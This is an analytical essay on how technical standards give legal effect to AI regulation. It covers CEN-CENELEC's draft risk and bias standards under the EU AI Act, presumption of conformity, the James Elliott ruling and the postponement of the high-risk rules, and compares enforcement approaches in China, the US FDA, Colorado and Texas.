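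Philippe Saint-Aubin, the trade unions' representative, who worked on standards for ETUC, did not want the committee to take over these decisions either. He said that "nobody wants standards to replace law and policy". He explained that national unions have different views and that uniform rules could leave some workers worse off. He preferred standards that require employers and workers to talk to each other.

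Galvagna interviewed only a few people, partly because most of JTC 21's experts are not publicly named, and the committee had barely started work. The interviews are good evidence of how some well-placed members understood their task, but not of what the committee would eventually write. The drafts are better evidence of that, and they mostly follow the approach Koene described.

### "Acceptable" risk in prEN 18228

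The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The version that JTC 21 submitted for public enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), sets out a process for providers of AI systems. A provider sets criteria for the risks it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the results with its criteria. It takes measures to reduce the risks, evaluates the risks that remain, and keeps monitoring the system after putting it on the market.

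Providers must set objective criteria for which risks they will accept, but CEN-CENELEC states in the scope that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The committee therefore leaves each provider to decide what is acceptable, and sets rules for how to make that decision.

For the hiring tool, one provider might accept any selection ratio above 0.50 and another might insist on 0.80. Both criteria are objective in that anyone applying them to the same figures would get the same answer, but the tool passes under the first and fails under the second. How much freedom providers have will depend on how strict the rules for setting criteria are. The draft has a separate clause on setting them, which covers individual risks and the overall risk that remains. The draft also makes management responsible for a policy on setting criteria, so a provider cannot wait for the test results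 and then choose a limit to suit them without departing from its own policy.

The draft's introduction describes its method as "product-safety-focused risk management", and some of its vocabulary comes from the standard on risk management for medical devices. The AI Act's definition of risk comes from the same tradition. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and so uses product-safety methods to protect fundamental rights.

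This definition suits a machine guard that might break and injure someone. It is harder to apply to the hiring tool, which rejects six of the 30 qualified applicants in group B. Those rejections are certain. People disagree about whether the rejections, or the gap between the two groups' selection rates, violate anyone's right to equal treatment, and an estimate of probability cannot settle that disagreement.

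Providers must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the draft defines as a stage of technical capability. Engineers can use the state of the art to find out how low an error rate a good tool can achieve. Galvagna argues that they probably can't use it to determine what level of risk to a fundamental right is acceptable, because there is no agreed metric for such risks and any proposed metric would be highly contested.

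Annex C of the draft has more on rights. It covers how their protection varies and how to set criteria for interfering with them, but it is informative rather than binding. An earlier draft of the quality management standard, *prEN 18286*, published by the Greek standards body ELOT, referred readers to an annex of prEN 18228 for the "scope and strength" of fundamental rights. It also described the rights as belonging to people "without any conditions". For most rights, this is legally compatible with asking companies how much risk to the rights is acceptable, though the two seem hard to reconcile. EU law allows governments to limit privacy, for example, if the limit is necessary and proportionate, but it allows no exceptions to the ban on torture. A provider that uses a single scale of acceptable risk for every right could easily miss this difference.

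These details may still change. DIN (2026), the German standards body, scheduled its public enquiry on the draft for 11 September to 11 November.

### "Unwanted" bias in prEN 18283

The draft on bias, prEN 18283, raises a question about what counts as bias. In February 2026, ETUC described the draft as addressing bias that a system's provider or deployer did not intend, given what they had specified. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as the employer in the hiring example.

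Some limit of this kind makes sense, because statisticians use "bias" for any systematic difference, and a hiring tool is supposed to treat qualified and unqualified people differently. A standard that required developers to remove every systematic difference would make the tool useless.

But the limit could exclude the cases that people care about. If an employer specifies that the software must reject anyone without a welding licence, the lower selection rate for women follows from the specification. The employer could say that it intended the rule, so the standard does not cover its effects. Under EU discrimination law, however, a neutral-looking rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage can be unlawful whatever the employer intended, unless the employer can justify it. Article 10 of the AI Act, on data, likewise does not mention intention. It requires providers to examine their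 data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law".

The official scope is less restrictive than the newsletter's summary. According to CEN, the draft covers the assessment and treatment of bias in the context of the AI Act, and this "includes" bias unwanted by the provider and deployer "according to their specification". "Includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias, and the reference to the Act could bring in unlawful discrimination whether or not anyone wanted it. An employer could still read the scope as limited to unintended bias. JTC 21 could prevent this by stating that the scope always covers bias the law prohibits.

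The choice of metric was also causing trouble. Davenport (2025), who led the working group responsible for the draft, presented an outline of it in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The outline had clauses on managing, assessing and reducing bias. He had written "help welcomed" beside the clause on measures of bias.

In the same presentation, Davenport explained why the group was not standardising the paragraph of Article 10 that allows providers to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Davenport's reasons were that the paragraph grants a conditional permission rather than setting a requirement, and that the committee had neither earlier work to build on nor the specific knowledge to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary". In this case, the committee recognised that the paragraph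 involved a legal balancing test.

### Can a committee standardise fundamental rights?

The case against treating fundamental rights like product safety draws on points that Galvagna and the interviewees made, especially David Filip, who led an ISO working group on trustworthy AI. It can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Product-safety standards work because people agree on the harm, such as injury, and can measure it on one scale.
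2. Risks to fundamental rights have no single scale, because an AI system can affect several rights in different ways.
3. Protecting one right can mean interfering with another, so someone must weigh them against each other in context.
4. Courts and legislatures have the expertise and legitimacy to do this, and standards committees do not.
5. Committees therefore cannot set acceptable levels of risk to rights as they set safety limits.

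As an example, Filip said a committee can work out how to minimise the number of workers killed by machinery, but not how much intrusion on workers' privacy is acceptable to prevent an injury. He called this an "unsolvable problem" for which JTC 21 would not take responsibility.

The argument makes product safety sound more settled than it is. Everyone could measure how hot the appliances were, but they disagreed about how hot was acceptable. The premise about scales is more convincing, and the hiring tool supports it even though that case involved only one right, the right to equal treatment. The argument is also right that rights need to be weighed in context. Missing a qualified candidate and missing a patient with cancer are both false negatives, but nobody would set the same limit for both.

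Courts and legislatures are the legitimate bodies to make these value judgements, but it doesn't follow that they have made them. Courts usually rule on a particular case after the harm has happened, while a developer needs a rule before the software goes on sale. The EU's legislature could have set thresholds but instead wrote "acceptable". In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) describe the resulting dilemma for CEN and CENELEC. They can answer the open questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or seek consensus among people with diverging interests, which may be impossible. Davis and Schmidt also see a risk that the resulting standards will be too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values.

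One reply is that standards can set the procedure and leave the balancing to law. Ho-Dac (2023) argues in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* that standards should take fundamental rights into account because the AI Act requires providers to reduce risks to those rights. A standard that ignored them would not support the law it was written for. In Ho-Dac's view, this does not mean the legislator is giving up the defence of citizens' rights. Standards can help developers understand how their systems affect rights and bring about compliance "at least partly".

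This argument is persuasive up to a point. If a provider has to write down its criterion, its reasons and its test results, a regulator can challenge them and a rejected applicant's lawyer can ask for them. Giovannini noted that even rules on record-keeping can affect a person's right to an effective remedy, so people who understand rights are useful even on a committee that writes only procedures. However, Galvagna found that such people face serious barriers to taking part.

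The reply fails if nobody does the balancing that the procedure leaves open. Koene expected public authorities to set thresholds. Where they have set none, prEN 18228 leaves the decision to the provider, which has an interest in choosing a criterion its own product meets. A court may eventually correct the provider, but only if someone brings a case, and by then the tool may have screened thousands of applicants.

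Another reply is that an imperfect common test is better than a different test for every company. If vendors can each choose a measure of fairness, each will be tempted to choose the one that makes its product look best, and an employer will learn very little from comparing their reports. With a common test, everyone can compare the tools, and critics can object to one published criterion instead of hundreds of private ones. JTC 21 could require every provider of hiring software to report selection ratios, error rates and the qualified share of those selected, all calculated in the same way, without setting a threshold or deciding which measure matters most.

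A common threshold is riskier, and the risk depends on what happens after a tool passes or fails. Under the traditional American approach that Knappenberger describes, a statistical disparity was only the start of a discrimination case. The employer could answer that its policy served a legitimate business purpose, and the applicant that a less discriminatory alternative existed. A crude threshold did limited damage because both sides could still argue about the context. A European standard that supports the AI Act can do more damage, because meeting it can create a legal presumption that the provider has complied. A tool that selected half of each group at random would have a selection ratio of 1. If the standard on bias relied on that ratio alone, the provider could claim the presumption on bias for a tool that ignores applicants' qualifications.

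## How the EU AI Act gives standards legal effect

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the provider of the random hiring tool could claim a **presumption of conformity**. If a high-risk AI system conforms to a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited, authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A European body such as CEN writes a harmonised standard at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission cites the standard by publishing its reference, essentially its number and title, in the EU's Official Journal.

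Under the presumption, a provider can show that it followed a cited standard, and a regulator who still suspects a breach then has to explain what is wrong. Without a cited standard, the provider has to persuade the regulator that its own methods achieve, say, an "appropriate level of accuracy". The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can rebut it with evidence, so the European Commission went too far in describing manufacturers that rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant".

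### From the Act to the Official Journal

The division of labour between EU lawmakers and standards committees dates from 1985, when the "New Approach" limited product legislation to "essential requirements". The AI Act's essential requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which the standards bodies can accept or refuse. It sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on AI in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, according to the request that replaced it in 2025. JTC 21 therefore began working out the details of a law whose wording could still change. Under the new request, CEN and CENELEC must report every six months, including on what they have done to help small firms and groups such as consumer organisations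 take part.

Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as the experts write the standards. Seven had registered as observers by early 2026, five of them from the unit that oversees the Act's implementation. They explain the law and point out problems, but they do not draft or vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and criticised their technical detail, structure, scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also reviews each draft before the public enquiry, so it can catch such problems early. Committees working under other EU laws have often learned only at the end that the Commission would not cite their text.

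The Commission assesses a standard against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it listed several of the criteria:

- The standard should be consistent with EU law, and should avoid interpreting legal requirements.
- It should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
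- Its tests should be reproducible, so that people can verify compliance objectively.
- Its requirements should concern the product, and not the competence or resources of the company.

These criteria suit boats better than AI. Where the Act uses a word like "acceptable", a committee interprets the law if it sets a limit and otherwise leaves the choice to each provider. prEN 18228 sets no limit, so the Commission will have to decide whether the draft's rules for how providers set their own criteria are strict enough to prevent arbitrary ones. The last criterion also fits EN 18286 poorly, because a quality management standard covers how a company runs itself, and the draft of EN 18286 included requirements on staff competence. The Commission cited EN 18286 anyway, so it presumably applies the checklist with some flexibility.

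If a member state or the European Parliament formally objects to a cited standard, the Commission reviews its own approval of the standard and can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Companies, charities and rejected job applicants cannot start this procedure themselves and have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

### EN 18286 and a company that scores exams

EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard to complete this process. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 on harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

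Suppose a company sells software that marks essays in a private language exam, and universities use the results to choose students. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists exam scoring as a high-risk use. Under Article 17, the company will need a quality management system, which means written policies and procedures that its staff follow. The system must include 13 things, among them a strategy for complying with the law, testing procedures, data management and the reporting of serious incidents.

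If the company follows EN 18286, it does not have to work out for itself what each of these items requires. If a regulator asks whether its incident-reporting procedure is good enough, the company can show that it does what the relevant clause requires. The regulator would then need a reason to think that the procedure still falls short of Article 17. Without the standard, the company would have to defend the design of the procedure as well as its use.

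The company must still prove that it follows the standard in practice, because a manual that nobody uses does not create a presumption of conformity. If the standard requires staff to investigate complaints about marks, the company needs records of complaints and investigations.

The company must also prove that the software itself is good enough, and EN 18286 gives it no presumption of conformity on that. Suppose the software comes within one mark of experienced examiners on 95% of all essays, but on only 80% of essays by Vietnamese speakers. A good quality management system should lead the company to discover this gap. Other articles of the Act address whether 80% is an "appropriate" level of accuracy and whether the gap amounts to discrimination. CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as part of a broader suite, and the standards on data, bias and accuracy were unfinished when the Commission cited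 it. Where harmonised standards do not fully cover a requirement, Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to state how the provider will meet it.

Even a company with a presumption of conformity for every article could still face regulatory action or legal claims. Under Article 82 of the Act, if a national authority finds that a high-risk system complies with all the rules but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company to deal with the risk. A student can also bring a claim under discrimination or data protection law, where the AI Act's presumption does not apply.

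The company may ignore EN 18286 and justify its own quality management system. Small and medium-sized enterprises can use a simplified version of the system, an option the EU limited to firms with fewer than ten employees until 2026. Manufacturers that already run a quality system under another product law can add the AI parts to it. But for a firm with few lawyers, buying a standard is likely to be cheaper than developing and defending its own method.

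The wording of Article 40 raises doubt about even the limited benefit under Article 17. As adopted in 2024, it gives high-risk systems a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Article 17 is in the next section, among the obligations of providers. The Commission requested a standard for Article 17 and takes the view that such a standard can give the presumption. That is the sensible reading, because otherwise there would have been little point in requesting the standard. On the 2024 wording alone, however, a court could take a narrower view.

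### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17

The Commission did not accept ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international management-system standard for AI, for Article 17, although many companies would have found that convenient. Its assessment found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system.

ISO's management-system standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which organisations usually apply to their own objectives. The AI Act uses a product-safety definition based on harm. For the exam company, the possible loss of its largest customer is a risk in ISO's sense but not in the Act's. Unfairly low marks for Vietnamese speakers are a harm under the Act even if no customer objects. Under an approach based on objectives, how seriously the company treats these low marks depends partly on whether fair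 marking is one of its objectives.

In practice the difference is smaller than the definitions suggest. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, so a conscientious company using it would probably find the problem with the marks, but would have more freedom in deciding what to do next. BSI (2026) compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. It found that companies can choose which of ISO/IEC 42001's data-management controls to apply, and that neither standard covers reporting serious incidents under the Act, communicating with authorities, or having a strategy for legal compliance. BSI sells standards and gains from demand for a new one, but Article 17 does list all three duties.

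BSI recommends EN 18286 as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001 rather than a replacement. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company the presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### The James Elliott ruling

The Commission could reject ISO/IEC 42001 because a standard has no special status in EU law until the Commission cites it. In a 2016 case about crushed stone, the EU's Court of Justice explained what legal status a standard has after it is cited.

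James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin with stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued for breach of contract, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the standard, so the Court first had to decide whether it had authority to interpret a document written by a private organisation.

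The Court ruled that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law. The standard implemented an EU directive, and the Commission had published its reference. Being part of EU law did not make it compulsory. The Court emphasised that the Commission requests such standards, monitors the work on them and controls when they take legal effect. The Commission's supervision thus became part of the justification for giving a private text legal force.

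The Court also held that the presumption under EU construction law did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was of adequate quality under Irish law on the sale of goods. Similarly, if the exam company's software marks badly, the exam board could win a contract claim against the company even though it followed EN 18286 throughout.

The ruling caused difficulties for the Commission when Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked whether the AI standards were under democratic control. The Commission denied responsibility for their technical content but noted that it could refuse to endorse a finished standard (European Commission, *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). The group complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025 and asked the Commission to reconcile its answer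 with the ruling, which requires "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work (Anjinho, 2025).

The Commission replied that the complaint had quoted it incompletely. It accepted that it must monitor the process and check final drafts before citing them. But it said it is "not empowered to interfere" in the technical content as long as the procedure is lawful and the standard meets the essential requirements.

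In principle, the Commission can refuse to cite a standard without having the power to rewrite it. In practice, it sometimes has to judge a standard's technical content to decide whether the standard meets the essential requirements. If the law sets a noise limit in decibels, the Commission can check that a standard uses the same limit and leave the choice of microphone to engineers. But the AI Act requires providers to look for bias that could lead to discrimination, and whether a standard on bias does enough depends on technical choices about metrics and thresholds. The Commission cannot properly review such a standard without judging those choices. If it then cites the standard, it has accepted them and shares responsibility for them.

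The Commission also told the Ombudsman what it had changed since the ruling. Its officials now have guidance on checking standards before citation, and it publishes references in the part of the Official Journal for legislation instead of the part for notices. It listed its handbook on European standardisation as one of the changes, although the edition it cited dates from 2015, the year before the ruling.

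On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman closed the inquiry without finding maladministration. She concluded that standards receive "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more open about their procedures.

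Her finding is good evidence that the Commission takes the reviews seriously, since the Commission had given her documents to inspect, including some from the standards bodies. It is weaker evidence of how the Commission will treat the hardest standards, because only one AI Act standard was in the Official Journal at the time, and it deals with company procedures. The Commission had not yet decided whether to cite a standard on bias or acceptable risk.

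### Common specifications

If the standards bodies fail to deliver a standard, the Commission can write the technical requirements itself. Article 41 of the AI Act calls these **common specifications**. A system that follows them gets the same kind of presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard.

The Commission can adopt common specifications only if it has already requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, or produced standards that fail to comply with the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard covering the same requirements and no prospect of one "within a reasonable period". The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes companies, civil society and academics. A committee of national representatives votes on the text. If the Commission later cites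 a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the specifications that overlap with it.

Common specifications are harder to ignore than standards, because a provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. They are also set by public authorities, so if one set a threshold for bias in exam marking, people who objected would know that the Commission had proposed it and national governments had voted on it.

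One of these conditions was met when CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline. But in February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications. It valued standards for reflecting the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate.

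Guidance would help companies understand the law but would not give them a presumption of conformity. A shortage of experts may have contributed to the Commission's caution. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a lack of technical expertise. The Commission had enough experts to review JTC 21's drafts, but it would have needed many more to write a full set of requirements, and it would probably have had to recruit them from the same small group.

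The conditions in Article 41 also give the Commission reason to wait. As long as CEN and CENELEC can credibly promise a standard soon, the Commission will find it hard to argue that it expects none within a reasonable period. The standards bodies can therefore miss their deadline by a wide margin and still keep the job of writing the standard.

### How late standards helped to postpone the high-risk rules

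In July 2026, the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems and set new dates for them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as exam scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

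The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the first of the original deadlines. In its preamble, the EU cites the late standards and the lack of common specifications and other guidance as reasons for the delay. It argues that without this support, companies' costs would have risen too much to justify keeping the original date. Member states had also been slow to set up enforcement authorities, so the EU might have postponed the rules even if JTC 21 had finished on time.

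The Commission originally proposed that the rules apply a fixed number of months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the two dates in the table. A private committee's progress would therefore have partly determined when a public law took effect. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, preferred fixed dates. This made the timetable predictable and removed the committee's influence over the start date, but it also gave companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed, however quickly JTC 21 works.

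JTC 21 had no legal power to postpone the rules. They could have applied in August 2026 without any cited standards, since providers can always justify their own methods. Elected politicians and national governments decided that this would cost too much. They faced that choice partly because the Act's requirements are so general. If the Act had set numerical limits, companies would have known much earlier what they had to achieve, even without a standard method for measuring it.

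Still, the episode shows that a private timetable can strongly influence public law. When legislators rely on standards to make a law workable, the law is hard to enforce until the standards exist. A company that wants the rules to start later benefits from a slow committee, even if nobody slows the drafting on purpose, and faces no penalty for the delay. The delay harms the applicants and exam candidates whom the rules are meant to protect, and few of them can influence the pace of work.

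Under the new regulation, the Commission, rather than CEN and CENELEC, must ensure that support for companies is ready in time. The regulation also increases the EU's reliance on standards. The Commission must request more of them, "without undue delay", for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and another product law. These must build on the standards already cited under each law, so the standards bodies cannot finish them until JTC 21 has finished its AI standards and the Commission has cited them. Machinery manufacturers will be able to use standards cited under the AI Act to claim a presumption of conformity with machinery law until that law has its own AI standards.

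The postponement will affect some systems long after 2027. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the rules start to apply, the Act's grace period lets it keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Under the original timetable, the exam company would have had to launch its software before August 2026 to benefit. Now it can launch in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to private exam boards for years, without ever having to show under the AI Act that the software marks Vietnamese speakers fairly.

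## Other ways to make a standard enforceable

The AI Act rewards companies for following a cited standard but does not force them to. China makes some standards compulsory. American regulators write standards into their rules. American states have offered a legal defence to companies that follow standards, or required companies to disclose which ones they use. Government buyers can put a standard into a contract, and courts can treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. How well these methods work depends on the wording of the standard as well as the law behind it.

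### Four conditions

A requirement is enforceable when four conditions hold:

- it is precise enough that a company or system can fail it
- someone has a duty to meet it
- a competent checker can find out whether they have met it
- an authority can impose a sanction if they have not.

Suppose a standard for the exam-marking software contains two clauses, "the provider shall consider relevant risks" and "the error rate shall not exceed 2%".

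A provider could satisfy the clause on risks with the minutes of one meeting, at which staff listed three risks and decided that none mattered. A checker might think they missed the most important risk, that the software marks Vietnamese speakers unfairly. She would struggle to call this a failure, because the clause does not specify which risks are relevant or what considering them involves. Only a provider with no records at all would clearly fail. The committee could fix this without setting a threshold, by requiring providers to compare the software's accuracy for candidates with different first languages and to record what they did about any gap.

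A provider can fail the 2% clause, but the checker still needs a test method. Someone must define an error in marking an essay and decide which essays to use and how many. Software with a true error rate of 3% has a 42% chance of passing a test on 100 randomly chosen essays, which allows at most two errors. On 1,000 essays, that chance falls to about 3%. A provider that chooses the essays can leave out most of those by Vietnamese speakers.

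Neither clause binds anyone on its own, because "shall" in a standard means only that a company must do something before it can claim to follow the standard. The duty to comply and the penalty for failing to comply have to come from outside the standard.

| Technique | AI example | Who must prove what | Who can impose a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standard | China's labelling standard, in force since September 2025 | The regulator shows that a label is missing or wrong | Regulators |
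| Incorporation by reference | US quality rules for medical devices, including AI software, in force since February 2026 | The regulator shows that the maker departed from the named edition | The regulator, or a court at its request |
| Legal defence | Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026 | The state shows a violation, and the company shows that the defence applies | A court, in a case brought by the attorney general |
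| Duty to disclose | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state shows that the company did not publish its framework or did not follow it | A court, in a case brought by the attorney general |
| Procurement condition | US federal contracts for language models, under an order of July 2025 | The supplier shows that it qualifies, and later the buyer shows a breach | The buyer, by ending the contract |
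| Evidence of reasonable care | Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026 | The claimant shows carelessness that caused harm | A court |

### Mandatory standards in China

China's Standardization Law divides national standards into mandatory ones, marked GB, and recommended ones, marked GB/T. Companies may not make, sell or import a product, or provide a service, that fails a mandatory standard. The government approves these standards, although companies help draft them.

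GB 45438-2025 sets out how to label AI-generated content. It took effect on 1 September 2025, together with rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other authorities on who must do the labelling. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear, and another in the file's metadata that says the content is AI-generated and names the service that made it. An inspector needs no knowledge of AI to check whether the characters in a visible label on an image are large enough. Their height must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side, which is 54 pixels for an image of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels.

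AI-generated content that has no label is harder to identify. The rules give much of this work to online platforms, which must check uploaded files for the metadata. If a platform finds none but detects other signs of AI generation, it must tell users that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. The standard specifies precisely how to word and place that warning, but no detection method is reliable enough to identify AI-generated content with the same precision.

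Recommended documents can also have a lot of influence in China. In 2024, the national committee on cybersecurity standards issued technical requirements for generative AI services. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it ought to refuse, and the content to avoid includes anything that violates "core socialist values". Providers use the document for the security assessment they submit before offering a chatbot to the public. The 95% threshold is as easy to enforce as the 2% error rate, but it also makes political censorship easier to enforce, so a requirement can be bad even if it meets all four conditions.

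### Incorporation by reference

A legislature or regulator can also make an existing standard binding by naming it in a legal text, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Since 2 February 2026, the quality rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have incorporated ISO 13485:2016, a management-system standard for medical devices, so a company that sells software for finding tumours on scans now has to follow a standard written by an ISO committee. The FDA inspects manufacturers and can issue warning letters or ask a court to stop sales.

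Under US federal rules, an agency that incorporates a standard into a regulation adopts only the edition it names, which is identified by the year in the standard's number. Later editions have no legal effect until the agency amends the regulation. If ISO rewrites ISO 13485, the FDA must normally publish a proposal and invite comments before American manufacturers have to follow the new text.

This keeps the FDA responsible for what the law requires, but the law can fall behind new editions of the standard. Manufacturers that sell worldwide may then have to follow the new edition abroad and the old one in the United States. The problem would be worse for a standard on testing language models, which could be out of date before an agency finished its consultation.

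### The framework behind the American defences

Colorado and Texas took a gentler approach by giving a legal defence to companies that follow a recognised framework. Both states chose NIST's work as their main reference.

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. It has four functions. An organisation assigns responsibility and writes policies under "govern", and works out what a system is for and whom it could affect under "map". It tests the system and tracks the risks under "measure", and decides which risks to deal with, and how, under "manage". NIST divides each function into more specific outcomes, such as evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results.

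The framework does not define what result is good enough, and NIST states that it does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. A companion document from July 2024, the *Generative AI Profile*, covers 12 risks, including invented facts and help with making weapons, and lists more than 200 suggested actions.

This makes the framework closer to "shall consider relevant risks" than to "shall not exceed 2%". NIST wrote it to help organisations think about risk, and they are free to use only the parts that suit them. When a law rewards "compliance" with such a document, a court has to decide how many of its suggestions a company can ignore and still comply.

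### Colorado's defence, which never applied

The Colorado General Assembly passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, *Senate Bill 24-205*, in 2024. It would have required companies that developed or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company would have had a defence if it could prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It would also have had to prove that it otherwise complied with the latest version of NIST's framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, or with another recognised framework at least as strict as the law.

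Suppose an employer's own review had found that its hiring software treated women unfairly, and the employer had fixed the problem. If the employer could show that it followed both documents, a suit by the attorney general would have failed. A rejected applicant could still have sued under ordinary discrimination law, because the defence applied only to suits by the attorney general.

No company ever used the defence, because the law was "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis had reservations when he signed it, and the legislature postponed it to June 2026 (Rice, *SB 189*, 2026). The AI company x.AI then challenged it in federal court. The attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, and the judge ordered him to wait until the court had ruled on x.AI's request for an injunction. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine,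 *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk management and the defence. If software contributes to a decision against someone, the company must explain the software's role. The person can have wrong data corrected and can ask for human review, where this is commercially reasonable. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

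It is unclear how strictly he will enforce even these duties. The detailed rules were still in draft in October, when the department promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise does not bind future decisions and leaves companies uncertain.

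Colorado's experience shows that a legal defence gives companies little reason to follow a standard unless they face liability without it. Under the 2024 law, a company had a reason to adopt NIST's framework because it could otherwise be liable for careless discrimination. The new law removed both the liability and the defence. Companies can still face claims under the state's older discrimination laws, but the AI law no longer offers any legal benefit for following a standard.

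### Texas's narrower defence

Texas's law survived and has applied since 1 January 2026. Lawyers disagree about how much protection it gives. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says a company is not liable if it "substantially complies" with NIST's framework or a similar standard. Another firm, Shook, Hardy & Bacon, reads the defence more narrowly, as protecting companies that discover their own violations.

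The wording supports the narrower reading. Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a company is not liable for a violation that it discovers in one of four ways:

- feedback from someone who believes there has been a violation
- testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's *Generative AI Profile* or another recognised framework.

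NIST's document therefore matters only to a company that relies on an internal review. A company that finds the problem through testing can use the defence without following any framework, and following one does not protect a company that learns of the problem from the attorney general. The Texas defence, unlike Colorado's, does not expressly require the company to fix the problem, though a separate clause gives every company 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can sue.

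The duties are narrow too. Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and unequal results alone do not prove intent. The welding employer from earlier, whose software rejects more women because fewer of them hold a licence, would probably not need a defence. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have cured to $200,000 for one it could not, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. But the state must first prove unlawful intent, which few companies would discover in an internal review.

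### Who writes the law when it refers to the latest edition?

Both states referred to the newest version of NIST's work, so the law could change whenever NIST published a revision. Critics object that companies must then follow a text that no elected person has voted on, instead of the one legislators approved. The objection is stronger when a private body writes the standard. Colorado's reference to ISO/IEC 42001 gave no year, so a court might have had to decide whether a new edition from ISO and the IEC changed the defence. Colorado would have no vote on that edition, because the voters are national bodies from dozens of countries.

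American courts take the objection seriously. In 1997, the Texas Supreme Court held that the legislature had given too much public power to a private foundation that farmers ran to eradicate the boll weevil. The court asked, among other things, whether a public authority could review the foundation's decisions, whether the people affected had a voice in it, whether it had a financial interest and whether the legislature had given it enough guidance. A standards committee full of companies that sell AI would do badly on several of these questions.

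Defenders of the technique can reply that following NIST's profile gives a company in Texas a defence but isn't required. A company that dislikes the new version can choose another recognised framework. Naming a fixed edition also has a drawback, because it could protect a company for following advice that everybody knows is out of date.

The reply works for companies but not for the people the law protects. If a new edition is weaker, companies can do less and keep their defence, and someone harmed by the software had no say in the change. NIST is a public agency, but that does not help them much. In July 2025, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework. A state that refers to the latest version accepts in advance whatever a future federal administration adds or removes.

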